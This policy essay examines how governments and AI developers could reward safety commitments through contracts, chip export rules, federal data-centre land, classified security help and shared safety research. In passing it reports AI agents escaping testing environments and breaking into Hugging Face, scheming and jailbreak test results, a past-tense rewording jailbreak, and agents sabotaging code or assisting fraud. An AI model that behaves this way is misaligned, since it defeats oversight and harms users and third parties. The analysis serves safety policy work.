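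A coalition that forbids certain military uses should expect the Pentagon to favour companies outside it. The Pentagon might be more receptive to commitments that don't restrict how it uses a product. For example, it has its own reasons to want suppliers to protect model weights from theft and to test whether models obey instructions.

Contracts are also a less dependable reward when parts of government disagree. Under California's March order, the state's information security chief must review new federal supply-chain labels and help agencies keep buying from a company if its label seems improper. The Governor of California's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026) presented this as a way to separate state purchasing from federal decisions. A developer that holds to a rule could therefore lose one government's business over it and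 keep another's.

A government that wants to exclude holdouts would probably be on firmer legal ground if it published a safety requirement in advance and turned down bidders that failed it than if it declared a holdout a threat to national security. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that, at the appeal hearing over the supply-risk label, Anthropic's lawyer argued that officials could simply not buy Claude if it did not meet the government's needs.

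### Which holdouts could contracts move?

Large companies appear to care about federal business. When AI agents' escapes from testing environments alarmed Washington in the summer of 2026, technology companies pitched ideas to keep receiving federal contracts, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*. But the companies that have refused to cooperate are often not the ones with the most federal business to lose.

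Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the White House accord of September 2026, and both sell a lot of cloud computing to the government. Officials could probably persuade the two companies to accept the accord's four commitments by adding them to cloud contracts. The safety gain might be small, since the accord requires little of its signatories.

Meta would be harder to persuade with government contracts. Its revenue was about $200 billion in 2025, nearly all of it from advertising, so a $200 million contract would add about 0.1%. It also offered its Llama models to federal agencies for free. Government business may matter more to Meta if it starts selling access to the models it now keeps private, but contracts of this size would not pay for a month's delay.

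xAI had far lower revenue than OpenAI or Anthropic when it won its Pentagon contract, so the money would once have been a strong incentive. It has been part of SpaceX since February 2026. SpaceX depends heavily on government contracts for rocket launches, which gives officials a much larger reward to withhold. The government also depends on SpaceX to put satellites and astronauts into orbit, and it would struggle to carry out a threat to stop buying from the company over an AI safety rule.

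Government contracts offer the most influence over small American companies that sell mainly to public agencies, and the least over foreign developers that the US government would not buy from anyway. The small companies usually build on someone else's model, but an agency could require its suppliers to use only models from audited developers. OpenAI or Google would then risk losing sales through hundreds of smaller firms as well as their own direct sales to the government. The rule would put less pressure on a developer that gives its models away, because that developer earns little or nothing when another company builds a product on them.

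## Can access to chips, power and federal land be tied to safety?

A developer needs chips, electricity and a data centre site to train a model, whereas it can do without government customers. Governments own some of the best sites, influence how quickly a data centre gets power, and decide which chips can be exported. A few private companies control most of the remaining access to these inputs.

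### Why physical inputs are easy to withhold

Two developers can't use the same chip at once, so a supplier can exclude a holdout by selling to someone else. Few suppliers would need to agree. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, while each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59.

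Frontier AI is also hard to hide because training it takes so much power. Belfield expected the largest training runs of 2030 to need about 5 gigawatts. That could power about 3.75 million homes, based on the figure of 750,000 homes per gigawatt in ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026).

The drawback of rewarding members with chips and power is that they can build more capable models sooner. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger comes from capability getting ahead of safety research. A coalition that gave a developer an extra data centre in return for a few weeks of testing could therefore increase the risk. It would be safer to give members priority for chips and power that some developer would use anyway.

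### The federal sites order of January 2025

In his last week in office, President Biden signed *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), an order that offered developers federal land in return for security and testing. The order required the Defense and Energy departments to each look for at least three sites where companies could build data centres for frontier AI, with a target of full operation by the end of 2027. Companies would own the data centres and pay a market price for the land, so the main benefit was a suitable site with faster permits.

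The order told the departments to include these duties in the leases, among others:

- Follow government standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security, which would protect model weights as well as buildings.
- Sign an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, to evaluate models for national-security and other significant risks.
- Take part in regular assessments of what the models developed there meant for national security.
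- Report investors, and limit the role of any that the government considered a security risk.
- Obtain enough new clean power to match the data centre's use hour by hour.

The testing duty covered every model a company developed, ran or stored at the site. But a developer with data centres elsewhere could have kept its riskiest models off federal land, so the duty would have constrained a company with one large campus more than a company with dozens.

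President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025 and replaced it with *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), which offers more benefits with fewer conditions. A data centre project can qualify if its sponsor commits at least $500 million or if it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand. It may then receive loans, grants, tax incentives, faster environmental reviews and federal land. The new order does not require developers to let anyone evaluate their models.

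The Energy Department announced its first four sites the next day, according to Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*. No developer had leased any of these sites under the old terms, so it is unknown whether a developer would have accepted government testing in exchange for land.

### What the Energy Department asks for now

The security conditions remained in part. The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), for its Oak Ridge site in Tennessee, accepted bids only from US companies with majority American ownership and control. The department would check bidders for foreign influence before choosing one, and keep checking throughout the lease. A company would have 15 business days to report a relevant change, such as a new foreign owner. The department could end the lease if it found a serious risk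 that the company could not fix, and the company could not appeal the finding.

The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposals* for its Savannah River site in South Carolina had similar ownership rules. In July 2026, the department's nuclear security agency chose the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease there for a 1-gigawatt data centre. NNSA (2026) announced that any final agreement is subject to "safety and security evaluations", but did not explain what they would cover. Because the site is a former nuclear weapons site, the evaluations may have nothing to do with AI models.

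Most of the new duties concern electricity. The Department of Energy's *Powering America's AI Future* describes the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, under which technology companies must supply or buy new power for their data centres, pay for grid upgrades and negotiate separate electricity rates. They must also invest in local jobs and work with grid operators.

| | January 2025 order | Current terms |
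|---|---|---|
| Security | Standards that cover model weights | Energy Department security rules for building on the site (Oak Ridge) |
| Model testing | Agreement with the AI Safety Institute | No duty in the July 2025 order |
| Ownership | Companies report investors and limit risky ones | Majority American ownership and foreign-influence checks (Oak Ridge, Savannah River) |
| Power | New clean power, matched hour by hour | New power and grid upgrades at the company's expense |

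These conditions can be expensive to meet. At Paducah, a former uranium plant in Kentucky, the energy company NextEra plans 2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of battery storage for a 1.8-gigawatt campus, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). The government can evidently attach demanding conditions to the use of its land. It has done so to protect electricity customers and keep out foreign influence, and could do so for model testing too.

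A testing duty in the Paducah lease would also need a clause passing it on to whichever developer rented the computers. Brookfield, which will run the data centre, is an investment firm, and Amentum is an engineering contractor. Neither is a frontier developer.

### Security conditions on exported chips

The Commerce Department's AI diffusion rule, also from January 2025, attached conditions to chips in foreign data centres. It let the United States and 18 close allies receive advanced chips with few limits, and it blocked nearly all sales to countries under US arms embargoes, such as China and Russia. Most other countries faced a national cap.

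A company could build beyond these caps if the department approved it as a trusted operator. To qualify, it had to meet strict federal standards for cloud security, protect its buildings, screen its staff and report on its chips. An American company also had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States, and could place no more than 7% in any one country outside the allied group.

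These conditions did exchange access for security, but they were meant to stop theft and diversion and did not include testing models for dangerous abilities.

The department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would withdraw the rule. It said the requirements would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-class. It returned to an older system in which exporters need licences for certain destinations, and the government negotiated some of the largest sales separately.

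Security conditions returned in those negotiations. In November 2025, the department allowed G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. The two companies received the same allowance, although G42 had signed the Seoul safety commitments and Humain, a newer company, had not.

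Another possible reward is support through the American AI Exports Program, which Trump created by executive order in July 2025. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, models and applications for foreign customers, and the government can provide loans and diplomatic support for the packages it selects. Each package must include measures to keep the models secure. The order does not require an outside safety evaluation, though the government could add that requirement.

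Export rules put little pressure on American developers that refuse to join a coalition, because a company does not need an export licence to buy chips for a data centre in Texas. The United States would probably need a new law to make domestic chip purchases depend on safety.

### Making chip access the incentive

Two proposals would make safety a condition of getting chips. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe suggested a coalition, led by the United States and its allies, whose members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits widely, and stopping non-members from undercutting the first two commitments. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, the 1950s programme that offered countries civilian nuclear technology under safeguards.

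The shared benefits would help compensate countries for the burden of regulation, while export controls on chips and cloud computing would keep outsiders from building unregulated frontier models. This resembles Nordhaus's climate club, except that outsiders lose access to an essential input instead of paying a tariff.

Belfield applies the same incentive to four institutions:

| Institution | What participants accept | How chips encourage participation |
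|---|---|---|
| National regulation of frontier AI | Risk assessments, security rules, data centre audits and tests before release | Only companies that comply may assemble enough chips for a frontier model |
| International AI Agency | Common standards and outside monitoring | Compliance helps to secure continued access to chips |
| Secure Chips Agreement | National regulation that the agency has certified | Countries without certification may not import advanced chips |
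| Allied public-private partnership | Joint development at highly secure sites | Members share computing power that few could afford alone |

National regulation matters most for a holdout because it applies directly to companies. Under Belfield's plan, developers would face extra duties when training used more than 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold that would rise over time. At first, they would have to notify the government. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually they might need permission to start training. Regulators could also require tests before release.

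To check for secret training, an auditor could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what it was calculating.

Belfield thought governments had already taken the first steps. One was Biden's 2023 order requiring American developers to report their largest training runs, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. The plan also becomes compulsory for any company that wants to stay at the frontier, so access to chips on these terms would effectively be a licence.

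### Smuggling, substitutes and retaliation

Chips are small and valuable, so people smuggle them. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That is enough for a good deal of AI research, but Belfield expected a frontier training run in 2030 to need tens of millions of chips like Nvidia's H100. Even if a run needed only 10 million, 140,000 chips would be 1.4% of the total. Smuggling therefore threatens limits on mid-sized developers more than limits on the largest ones.

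To counter smuggling, Belfield proposes giving each advanced chip a unique identity, recording every owner and carrying out random audits. Even without these measures, an American company that wanted to stay on good terms with its bankers and customers would find it hard to fill a data centre with smuggled chips.

Substitution is harder to prevent. A developer that could not buy chips might rent them from a foreign cloud company, use chips from a country outside the coalition, or find ways to get more from the chips it has. Belfield assumes that AI progress will keep depending heavily on computing power, and writes that the case for all four institutions would be much weaker if better algorithms reduced the need for it or if developers could spread training across many smaller sites. Now that AI is speeding up AI research, as Amodei describes, the possibility of better algorithms reducing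 that need deserves more weight than it did in 2024.

Countries can also retaliate. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in electronics and weapons. Friendly governments objected more mildly to the caps in the diffusion rule. A coalition that withheld chips from many countries would give them all a reason to develop their own, and its control over supply would weaken each time one succeeded.

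### What is an earlier opening worth?

Suppose the government helps a developer open a 1-gigawatt data centre six months sooner. This is plausible if officials move quickly, because the Energy Department expected preparation at its sites to take six to 18 months before construction, according to Perkins Coie. The Paducah project will cost more than $100 billion for 1.8 gigawatts, including its power supply, or about $56 billion per gigawatt.

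If the data centre earns 5% a year on that investment after all costs, including interest, six months of extra profit would be worth $1.4 billion. The developer receives this gain only once, but the duties in a lease continue. OpenAI's lease in Ohio runs for 20 years. Spread over that period at 8% interest, $1.4 billion is equivalent to about $140 million a year.

The cost of the duties is harder to estimate. The UK AI Security Institute had a budget of about £66 million in 2025, or roughly $90 million, which paid for testing several companies' models and a large research programme. Using the whole of that budget as a generous estimate for one developer's testing gives this result:

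| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Gain from opening six months sooner | $1.4 billion, once |
| The same gain spread over a 20-year lease | $140 million a year |
| Generous estimate for testing | $90 million a year |
| Left for security and other duties | $50 million a year |

Testing and some extra security therefore look affordable, especially since a sensible developer would pay for much of that security anyway. If each month of delay costs $100 million, the remaining $50 million would cover about 15 days of delay a year. A fully spent Pentagon contract might cover about the same.

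Power may be worth more than land. If a finished data centre had to wait six months for a grid connection, the developer would also pay interest on $56 billion that was earning nothing. At 8%, the interest would add $2.2 billion and raise the value of avoiding the delay to about $370 million a year over the lease.

The example's weak point is its assumption that federal help saves time. The Energy Department asked for offers at Paducah in November 2025 and expects construction to finish in 2031. Perkins Coie warned that complex leases and environmental reviews could slow such projects. At Oak Ridge, companies submitted proposals by December 2025, and in August 2026 the department turned them all down for the time being, according to Pounds in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. A federal lease offers no incentive if a private site would open just as soon.

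### Who needs the help?

One OpenAI lease shows how much outside help a developer may need. In August 2026, OpenAI leased a planned 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). The campus is on a Cold War nuclear site in Ohio (Law360, *2 Firms Guide Ohio Uranium Site Data Center Development*). Weeks before the lease, Nvidia was negotiating a guarantee of roughly $250 billion to make it possible (Smith 2026, *NVIDIA Eyes $250B Guarantee for OpenAI Lease*).

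Nvidia agreed to back the financing for the first 5 gigawatts and became the campus's exclusive chip supplier, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia*. That condition, which rules out other chips for 20 years, could cost far more than an annual audit. A lender or chip supplier could also ask for an audit but would have little reason to unless an accident threatened its money.

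Google is in a much stronger position because it designs its own AI chips, builds its own data centres and has enough income to finance them. Amazon also designs chips and runs the world's largest cloud business. Meta can pay for data centres from its advertising revenue, and xAI built its first large one in Memphis within months, using gas turbines while it waited for grid power. An offer of federal land would save these companies some trouble, but they could usually build without it.

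OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent much of their computing power, have the most to gain from government help, but they have already signed all five major pledges. Meta and xAI, which have refused more often, need the help less. Offers of land and power could therefore more easily keep willing members in a safety coalition, or persuade them to accept heavier duties, than bring in the main holdouts.

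A rule applied at the chip factory would reach further, affecting every frontier developer regardless of who designed its chips. Google and Amazon design chips but do not make them, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips. Such a rule would need Taiwan's cooperation and a government willing to interrupt chip supplies to its own most successful companies.

### Would a government in a race refuse anyone?

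Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the Paducah project would help ensure that "the United States wins the AI race". An official with that goal will hesitate to deny power to a leading developer for refusing a safety evaluation. Leaving a site empty also delays the jobs and tax revenue that local politicians expect.

Even so, the government keeps setting conditions. When the Army opened nine bases to data centre companies in November 2026, it required them to be able to keep a base running for 14 days if the public grid failed (Udinmwen, 2026, *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers*). Officials want the backup power enough to accept that the requirement may deter some companies. They would have to want model testing as much to make it a condition too.

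The government can more easily refuse a developer when another is ready to take its place. In July 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was helping to decide which AI company would receive government-controlled power at the Ohio site, Smith reported. The government was then well placed to ask each candidate what testing it would accept, because the power would be used whichever company won. OpenAI signed a lease for the site the next month, even though its agents had recently broken into Hugging Face. It is unclear whether safety played any part in the choice.

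Once a $56 billion data centre is running, the threat of losing it would outweigh almost anything its developer could save by breaking the rules, even if inspectors had only a small chance of noticing. But the threat is hard to believe, because closing the data centre would also deprive the country of computing power and perhaps cut off customers who had done nothing wrong.

Building in stages gives officials a smaller penalty that they might use. Amentum, for example, is negotiating a phased lease at Savannah River. If a developer using such a site refused an evaluation, the government could withhold the next phase until the developer agreed, while the computers already installed kept running.

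## What are classified threat briefings and state security help worth?

A frontier model's weights take up only a few terabytes, which makes them far easier to steal than the data centre that trained them. A thief could then run the model without the developer's safeguards. Foreign governments are the most dangerous thieves because they can combine hacking with bribery, planted employees and tampered equipment. Defending against them requires some help that only another government can provide, and that government could reserve it for developers that accept safety duties.

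### What a developer cannot buy

Private security firms can watch a developer's network, investigate a break-in and test its defences. These firms learn about threats mostly from attacks on their customers and from published cases. An intelligence agency can lawfully spy on foreign hackers, so it may learn of an attack while the hackers are still planning it.

Private checks on staff have a similar gap, because a developer can look up a recruit's criminal record and call former employers but can't search intelligence files for links to a foreign agency. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) draft the strictest vetting they think a private company could manage. Recruits would fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the government's own, and investigators would interview those in the most sensitive jobs. The draft still calls private vetting "inherently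 limited" and suggests that developers may need classified contracts, an agreement to share information with the government, or a new law.

A company also cannot buy a security clearance, which lets a person see classified information after a background investigation. A government agency or an already cleared contractor usually has to sponsor the company. A developer without cleared staff may get only a vague warning, because naming the suspect employee or the compromised equipment could expose the government's source.

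Governments can also advise on buildings that block electronic eavesdropping. During an attack, they can seize servers, arrest suspects or disrupt the attackers' computers abroad. A company that hacked back on its own would probably break the law.

### Where private defences run out

The research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels for model weights:

| Level | Attackers that the defences should stop | Example of what the level adds |
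|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights on servers only, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees | A programme to detect insider threats |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights |

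At the time, RAND thought that off-the-shelf products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. It described SL5 as "currently not possible" and said developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

The experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some believed that SL3 defences would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If either group were right, state help would be worth little to a developer, because it is valuable only if states can get past ordinary defences but not much better ones.

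Thiergart and her co-authors belong to a task force that wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft, though they do not necessarily endorse it. The draft assumes an attack equivalent to one by 1,000 specialists working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. It leaves open whether any private company can vet its staff well enough to resist such an attack.

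### Where developers stand in 2026

Developers do not publish their security levels, according to *Security*, a talk on protecting model weights. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* places frontier companies at roughly security level 3 (SL3), which would leave them vulnerable to attacks by states.

Anthropic has been fairly open about the limits of its defences. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to maintaining or improving a set of protections called ASL-3. According to the blog AI Lab Watch, Anthropic describes that standard as not covering state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company. In May 2025, Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders.

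The 2026 policy recommends that all frontier developers reach roughly SL4 by the time AI dramatically speeds up AI research. Amodei's account of 2026 suggests that this point is close or has already passed. But Anthropic says it cannot commit alone to its industry-wide recommendations. AI Lab Watch reports that Google DeepMind has also recommended security levels for its future models without committing to them.

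Intelligence agencies would not fix every security weakness. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the contractors had access for several weeks, although nobody took any model weights. A developer can prevent such incidents with better access controls, which it can buy or build itself.

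### The channels that already exist

The US government has set up or proposed several ways to share security information with AI companies:

| Channel | What it offers | Who can take part | Safety duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI information-sharing centre (proposed) | Alerts about AI-related threats, flaws and incidents | Companies and agencies; the details are unsettled | None announced |
| CISA's joint cyber defence group | Threat reports and coordination during incidents | Companies, US agencies and foreign partners | None |
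| NSA's AI Security Center | Security guidance and a way to share threat information | Anyone can read the published guidance | None |
| EO 14409 clearinghouse | Help with finding and fixing software flaws | AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure that volunteer | None in the order |

The information-sharing centre comes from President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan made the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the White House's cyber office responsible for it, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported that officials were still discussing the centre in February 2026 and did not want to duplicate what companies already had. IT-ISAC, the technology industry's own centre, had argued in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that existing centres could do the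 work. The government does not appear to have opened the new centre yet.

In January 2025, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is separate from CAISI, published a playbook that explains how AI companies can voluntarily report attacks and receive information in return (CISA, 2025). Partners can also see some publications before their release, according to CISA's *JCDC AI Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025). This early access is a small exclusive benefit, but developers can get it without accepting any safety duty.

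The NSA publishes much of its security advice, including guidance on protecting AI training data. It also offers free security services to companies with defence contracts. A developer can therefore qualify for extra protection by selling to the Pentagon, whatever its safety record.

In EO 14409, the White House gave the Treasury 30 days to form the clearinghouse with the NSA and CISA. It is meant to stop several teams from searching the same software for flaws, confirm the flaws they find, and decide which repairs are most urgent. This mainly protects people who use the software, and a holdout can install the repairs like anyone else. In *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis thought that the order's voluntary schemes might give developers credibility and closer ties to government. There is little public information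 about what the clearinghouse has done.

Information also flows from developers to the government. The think tank CNAS (2026) describes an attack in which people had only a supervisory role, and which Anthropic detected through its own monitoring. If the government excluded a holdout from these channels, it might stop hearing about such attacks.

### Trading protection for a view inside

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a trade in which companies that receive state help take on safety duties. Companies use their most advanced models internally before releasing them, and may never release some of them, so a government that sees only released products knows little about the models that could matter most.

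Under the proposal, a developer would give a government agency:

- a report on each advanced model's abilities and safeguards before staff begin using it
- the rules on who in the company may use the model, and for what
- the results of tests for dangerous abilities, and what the company did about them
- an emergency plan, which the company and the government would write together

In return, the government could protect the company's data centres, assign a team to assess threats against it, train its staff and give it priority during an attack. It might also let the company check recruits against special databases, subject to privacy rules. The package could also include land, power and faster permits.

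Officials need some of this information anyway, because they cannot design protection for a model without knowing what it can do and how the company uses it. Developers also seem to want the help. As Stix and her co-authors note, Anthropic asked the US government in 2025 to speed up security clearances for people who work in AI.

The paper only sketches this proposal, and incentives are not its main subject. It does not estimate what any of them is worth or which duties a company would accept in exchange. Some duties could be heavy, since the paper suggests that an agency might veto certain decisions about internal models when the stakes are high.

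There is also a political risk. Stix and her co-authors worry that a small group could use secret AI systems to seize power, yet their plan would give the public only a general outline of how companies govern these systems. Showing the systems to officials makes it harder for a company's leaders to misuse them secretly, but does not help if the officials are involved in the misuse. Sending the same reports to a committee of the legislature would reduce that danger.

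### Why a government would warn a holdout anyway

If the NSA discovered a foreign agent among the engineers of a developer that refuses all outside testing, a warning would help that developer, but it might help everyone else even more.

In a made-up example, the theft of a model would cost its developer $1 billion in lost business and do $10 billion of damage to other people. A government warning would reduce the chance of theft this year from 10% to 6%, so it would be worth $40 million to the developer (4% of $1 billion) and $400 million to everyone else. If the government withheld the warning because the developer refused to join a coalition, it would do ten times as much harm to the public as to the developer. The developer can work this out too, so it has little reason to believe a threat to withhold warnings.

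Silence would also make the members' security spending less effective, because when several developers have equally capable models, a thief only needs to steal from the least secure one.

### Warnings for all, deeper help for members

Some kinds of help are easier to refuse. Withholding a warning saves almost nothing, but a team of investigators can't be at two companies at once, and refusing to send it to a holdout leaves it free to protect a member. A government could therefore divide its help into tiers:

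| Help | Who gets it | What they accept |
|---|---|---|
| Specific warnings, urgent repairs, and help to stop a theft in progress | Every frontier developer | Nothing in advance |
| Regular classified briefings | Developers with cleared staff | Secrecy rules and a security audit |
| Staff vetting, advice on secure buildings, and a permanent threat team | Coalition members | Testing before release and reports on internal models |

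The government could withdraw the bottom tier gradually. In the draft standard by Thiergart and her co-authors, people with the closest access to the weights repeat their screening every 13 months. Officials could decline to renew the checks for a member that broke the rules, while still warning it about attacks. They can't take back what a developer has already learned, even if they stop future briefings.

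Tiers reduce the conflict but don't remove it. If the holdout has the most dangerous model, the threat team may do more good there than at any member. A developer that can count on emergency help may also spend less on prevention. The government could discourage this by charging holdouts for the help afterwards.

A large enough coalition might make security cheaper without withholding anything from non-members. Anthropic's policy says that developers under a credible industry-wide safety regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their model weights. Each could then concentrate on attackers outside the regime, but this would save little as long as the most capable hostile states remained outside it.

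### What the help costs a developer

State protection comes with restrictions on employees. Under the draft standard, employees in moderately sensitive jobs would have to report foreign contacts and limit outside work. Those with more access would also have to give notice of travel, and people responsible for the weights would face restrictions after leaving the company. At least two authorised people would have to be present in the most secure areas at all times.

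Protecting research ideas is even more disruptive than protecting weights, because ideas exist in conversations and people's memories. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes measures for the highest level of security, including staff with security clearances, a ban on remote work, travel restrictions and on-site living quarters. The experts consulted for the paper mostly agreed that strong protection would be expensive, but disagreed about when it was worthwhile. Those with intelligence backgrounds generally considered measures such as shielded rooms essential, while some cybersecurity specialists doubted their value.

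Limits on foreign staff could be especially harmful to developers. The United States generally gives security clearances only to its own citizens, and many leading AI researchers are from other countries. A developer that kept these researchers away from its most important work might lose them to one outside the coalition.

In the earlier example, suppose that deeper help cuts the chance of theft from 6% to 2%, which is worth another $40 million a year to the developer. If the restrictions slow its work by 2%, it loses about a week a year, or $24 million if each month of delay costs $100 million. The remaining $16 million would cover some testing and paperwork, or about five more days of delay. If the restrictions slowed its work by 4%, they would cost $48 million, more than the help was worth.

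Close ties to intelligence agencies have other drawbacks. Foreign customers may fear that the agencies can read their data. Employees with clearances may be unable to tell colleagues why a security rule changed or discuss a problem publicly. The relationship can also break down, as Anthropic's did when the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk.

Some developers would gain little from the help. RAND notes that guarding copies of a model is pointless once its weights are public, so a company that publishes all its weights needs protection mainly before release. Meta has more to protect now that it keeps the weights of Muse Spark private. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, which owns xAI, already do classified work for the government and have staff with security clearances. To persuade these four companies to accept safety duties, officials would have to offer them better protection than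 they already get as contractors.

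## Why is shared safety research a weak reason to join?

Members of a coalition could also offer a holdout their own safety research, such as better ways to test a model or stop it from misbehaving. But a holdout will probably get this research anyway, for these reasons:

1. Safety findings are cheap to copy.
2. Developers publish most of them.
3. A finding does the most good when the least careful developer uses it.
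4. Keeping it from holdouts therefore defeats its purpose.

Suppose a new method halves the chance of a serious accident. It would cut a careful developer's annual risk from 1% to 0.5%, and a careless developer's from 4% to 2%. Withholding the method from the careless developer would therefore forgo four times as much risk reduction as withholding it from the careful one.

A careless developer might ignore a safety method even if it were free. The Singapore Consensus found that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. Offering a method gives a holdout no reason to join if it would ignore the method anyway. If it would use the method, members who care about safety will hesitate to withhold it, and the holdout knows this, so it has less reason to join. Research works as an incentive mainly when a holdout wants it for a purpose other than safety, such as improving its product.

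### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

Even direct rivals publish safety findings. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which powered ChatGPT at the time. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards around its models so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved, but neither handed over an unreleased model.

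OpenAI (2025) compared the Claude models with its own:

| What OpenAI tested | What it found |
|---|---|
| Obeying the operator's instructions when a user contradicts them | Claude did slightly better than o3 and much better than the other OpenAI models |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) | Claude did worse than o3 and o4-mini, though grading errors explained much of the gap in one test |
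| Avoiding false statements | Claude refused to answer up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more errors |
| Scheming (deceiving people to pursue a hidden aim) | o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least |

Anthropic found no serious misalignment in any of the models it tested, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). But GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

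A developer outside the coalition could use much of the shared safety research. OpenAI reported that the Claude models were most vulnerable to users rewriting a forbidden request as a question about the past. Any developer could read that and try the same attack on its own models that day.

Other results were harder to use without expertise. One jailbreak test asked each model 60 forbidden questions in about 20 disguises, and a program graded the answers. Claude seemed slightly weaker than o3 and o4-mini until OpenAI's staff read a large sample of the answers and concluded that most of the difference came from grading errors. For example, when a landlord asked how to hide his prejudice against certain tenants, Opus 4 told him to use legitimate criteria and treat every applicant equally, but the program marked this as a failure. A developer that ran the same test with no one to check the grading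 could have spent weeks fixing the wrong problem.

Experienced testers are therefore a better membership benefit than their published results, because the testers can help only a few companies at once. Access to versions of a rival's models with fewer safeguards is also exclusive, and the rival can withdraw it. Soon after the exercise, Anthropic cut off a separate OpenAI team's access to Claude, saying the team had broken the terms of service by using Claude to improve competing products. According to All Global News' *openai co-founder calls for ai labs to safety-test rival models*, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba called the two events unrelated, and an Anthropic researcher wanted OpenAI's safety team to keep its access.

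But two companies can arrange such an exchange privately. A holdout may not even need one to learn how its models behave, because some of this research is public. Anthropic has described a project that tested models from four developers, including xAI, on more than 300,000 scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports further cases of frontier models misbehaving as agents, such as by sabotaging code or assisting fraud.

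### Research that also makes models more capable

Some safety research improves products enough to be worth keeping secret. The standard example is training a model on human feedback, which safety researchers helped develop to get models to do what people want. It later helped turn language models into products such as ChatGPT. Blomquist and colleagues call this problem "safety-capability entanglement". Sharing a safety advance may also spread abilities with military uses.

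OpenAI also concluded from the 2025 tests that reasoning helps with both capability and safety, because models that reason through a problem before answering tended to do best. However, Opus 4 did worse on the scheming tests with reasoning on than with it off.

A holdout might well join a coalition to learn a technique that makes its models both safer and more capable. But the company that invented the technique has a strong commercial reason to keep it secret, even from other members. If the coalition did persuade its members to share such techniques, the sharing would speed up their work on more capable models, as extra chips would.

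### What the Frontier Model Forum keeps for members

Other findings are too dangerous to publish. A collection of working jailbreaks helps engineers fix a model's safeguards, but it also helps anyone seeking instructions for a weapon. The main private channel for such material is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and those six were still the only members in June 2026. Members fund the Forum and supply its board, according to its *Our mission* page.

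The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page sets out the admission rules. A company must:

- show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale
- acknowledge publicly that these models pose risks, and publish its guidelines for assessing and reducing them
- show that it has safety reviews that can delay or suspend a release
- support safety research, including evaluations by outsiders
- take part in the Forum's work and help to fund it for at least three years

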